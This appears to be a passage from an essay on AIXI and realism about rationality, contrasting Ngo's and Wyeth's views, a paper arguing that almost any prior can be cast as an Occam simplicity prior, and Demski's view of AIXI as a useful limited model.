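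A member of the organisation replied that language models are the best approximation to AIXI we know of, and that AIXI Labs is trying to develop the theory to understand them. If so, the ugly designs were approximating the clean theory. But as with the example of π, calling language models an approximation to AIXI doesn't explain why they work so much better than MC-AIXI-CTW. The announcement also concedes that Wyeth's earlier model of language models' limitations had mostly failed to make correct predictions. There isn't yet much evidence that AIXI helps us understand real systems, though the organisation plans to test its ideas on them.

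### Realism without AIXI, and AIXI without realism

Ngo and Wyeth are now close to being counterexamples, in opposite directions, to the common assumption that realists about rationality favor AIXI and anti-realists don't.

Ngo now holds something like realism but still sees little use for AIXI. In a reply to Wyeth, Ngo agreed that AIXI-like agents and coalitions of subagents would converge in the limit of optimality. But Ngo thinks AIXI becomes relevant only for agents that can plan in the real world as precisely as the program Stockfish plans in chess, which is well beyond what Ngo would call superintelligence. Ngo thinks less capable agents need parts that think in different terms. One part might come up with a clever plan, and another might know from experience that such plans fail, even if it can't find the flaw.

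Ngo was replying to a comment in which Wyeth pointed out that MC-AIXI-CTW learns its games without any such parts. Wyeth also argued that parts stop mattering to an outside observer if they cooperate well enough. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms, but it behaves so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Ngo left these examples aside because the two had intuitions about them too different to resolve in writing.

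Some other reasons to reject AIXI have nothing to do with dualism. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proposes a standard that is meant to be as universal as AIXI without depending on how the agent encodes its hypotheses. The paper proves that, for any finite list of hypotheses, any prior that rules nothing out favours "simplicity" in some code, to within a factor of two, so almost anyone can claim to be following Occam's razor. For example, suppose you give three hypotheses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If you name them 0, 10 and 110, the lengths of the names give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each within a factor of two of your probability.

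Wyeth, by contrast, defends AIXI but expects theories of real agents to look more like biology. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and some hard limits from thermodynamics, but also many different mechanisms. Wyeth thinks maximising expected utility works well as a theory of ideal agents but doesn't expect "a very clean theory for bounded agents".

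One critic replied that the flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better theory, like the anomalies that physicists faced before Einstein. Wyeth saw no reason to expect bounded rationality to be as tidy as physics. Another critic argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power should approach the theory of unlimited agents as the limit rises. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but rightly pointed out that this doesn't show one exists. If one does, AIXI might be a special case of it, as Newton's laws are of Einstein's theory for slow objects.

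Demski is another example. He doesn't believe in a true rationality, but he considers AIXI's way of measuring simplicity very fruitful. A limited model can be useful without being a step toward a perfect one. Wyeth provisionally holds that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. One of those problems is how to teach an agent when some mistakes are permanent, a difficulty that textbook reinforcement learning assumes away. Researchers can use AIXI to study that problem whether or not anyone ever finds an exact ideal for Emmy.
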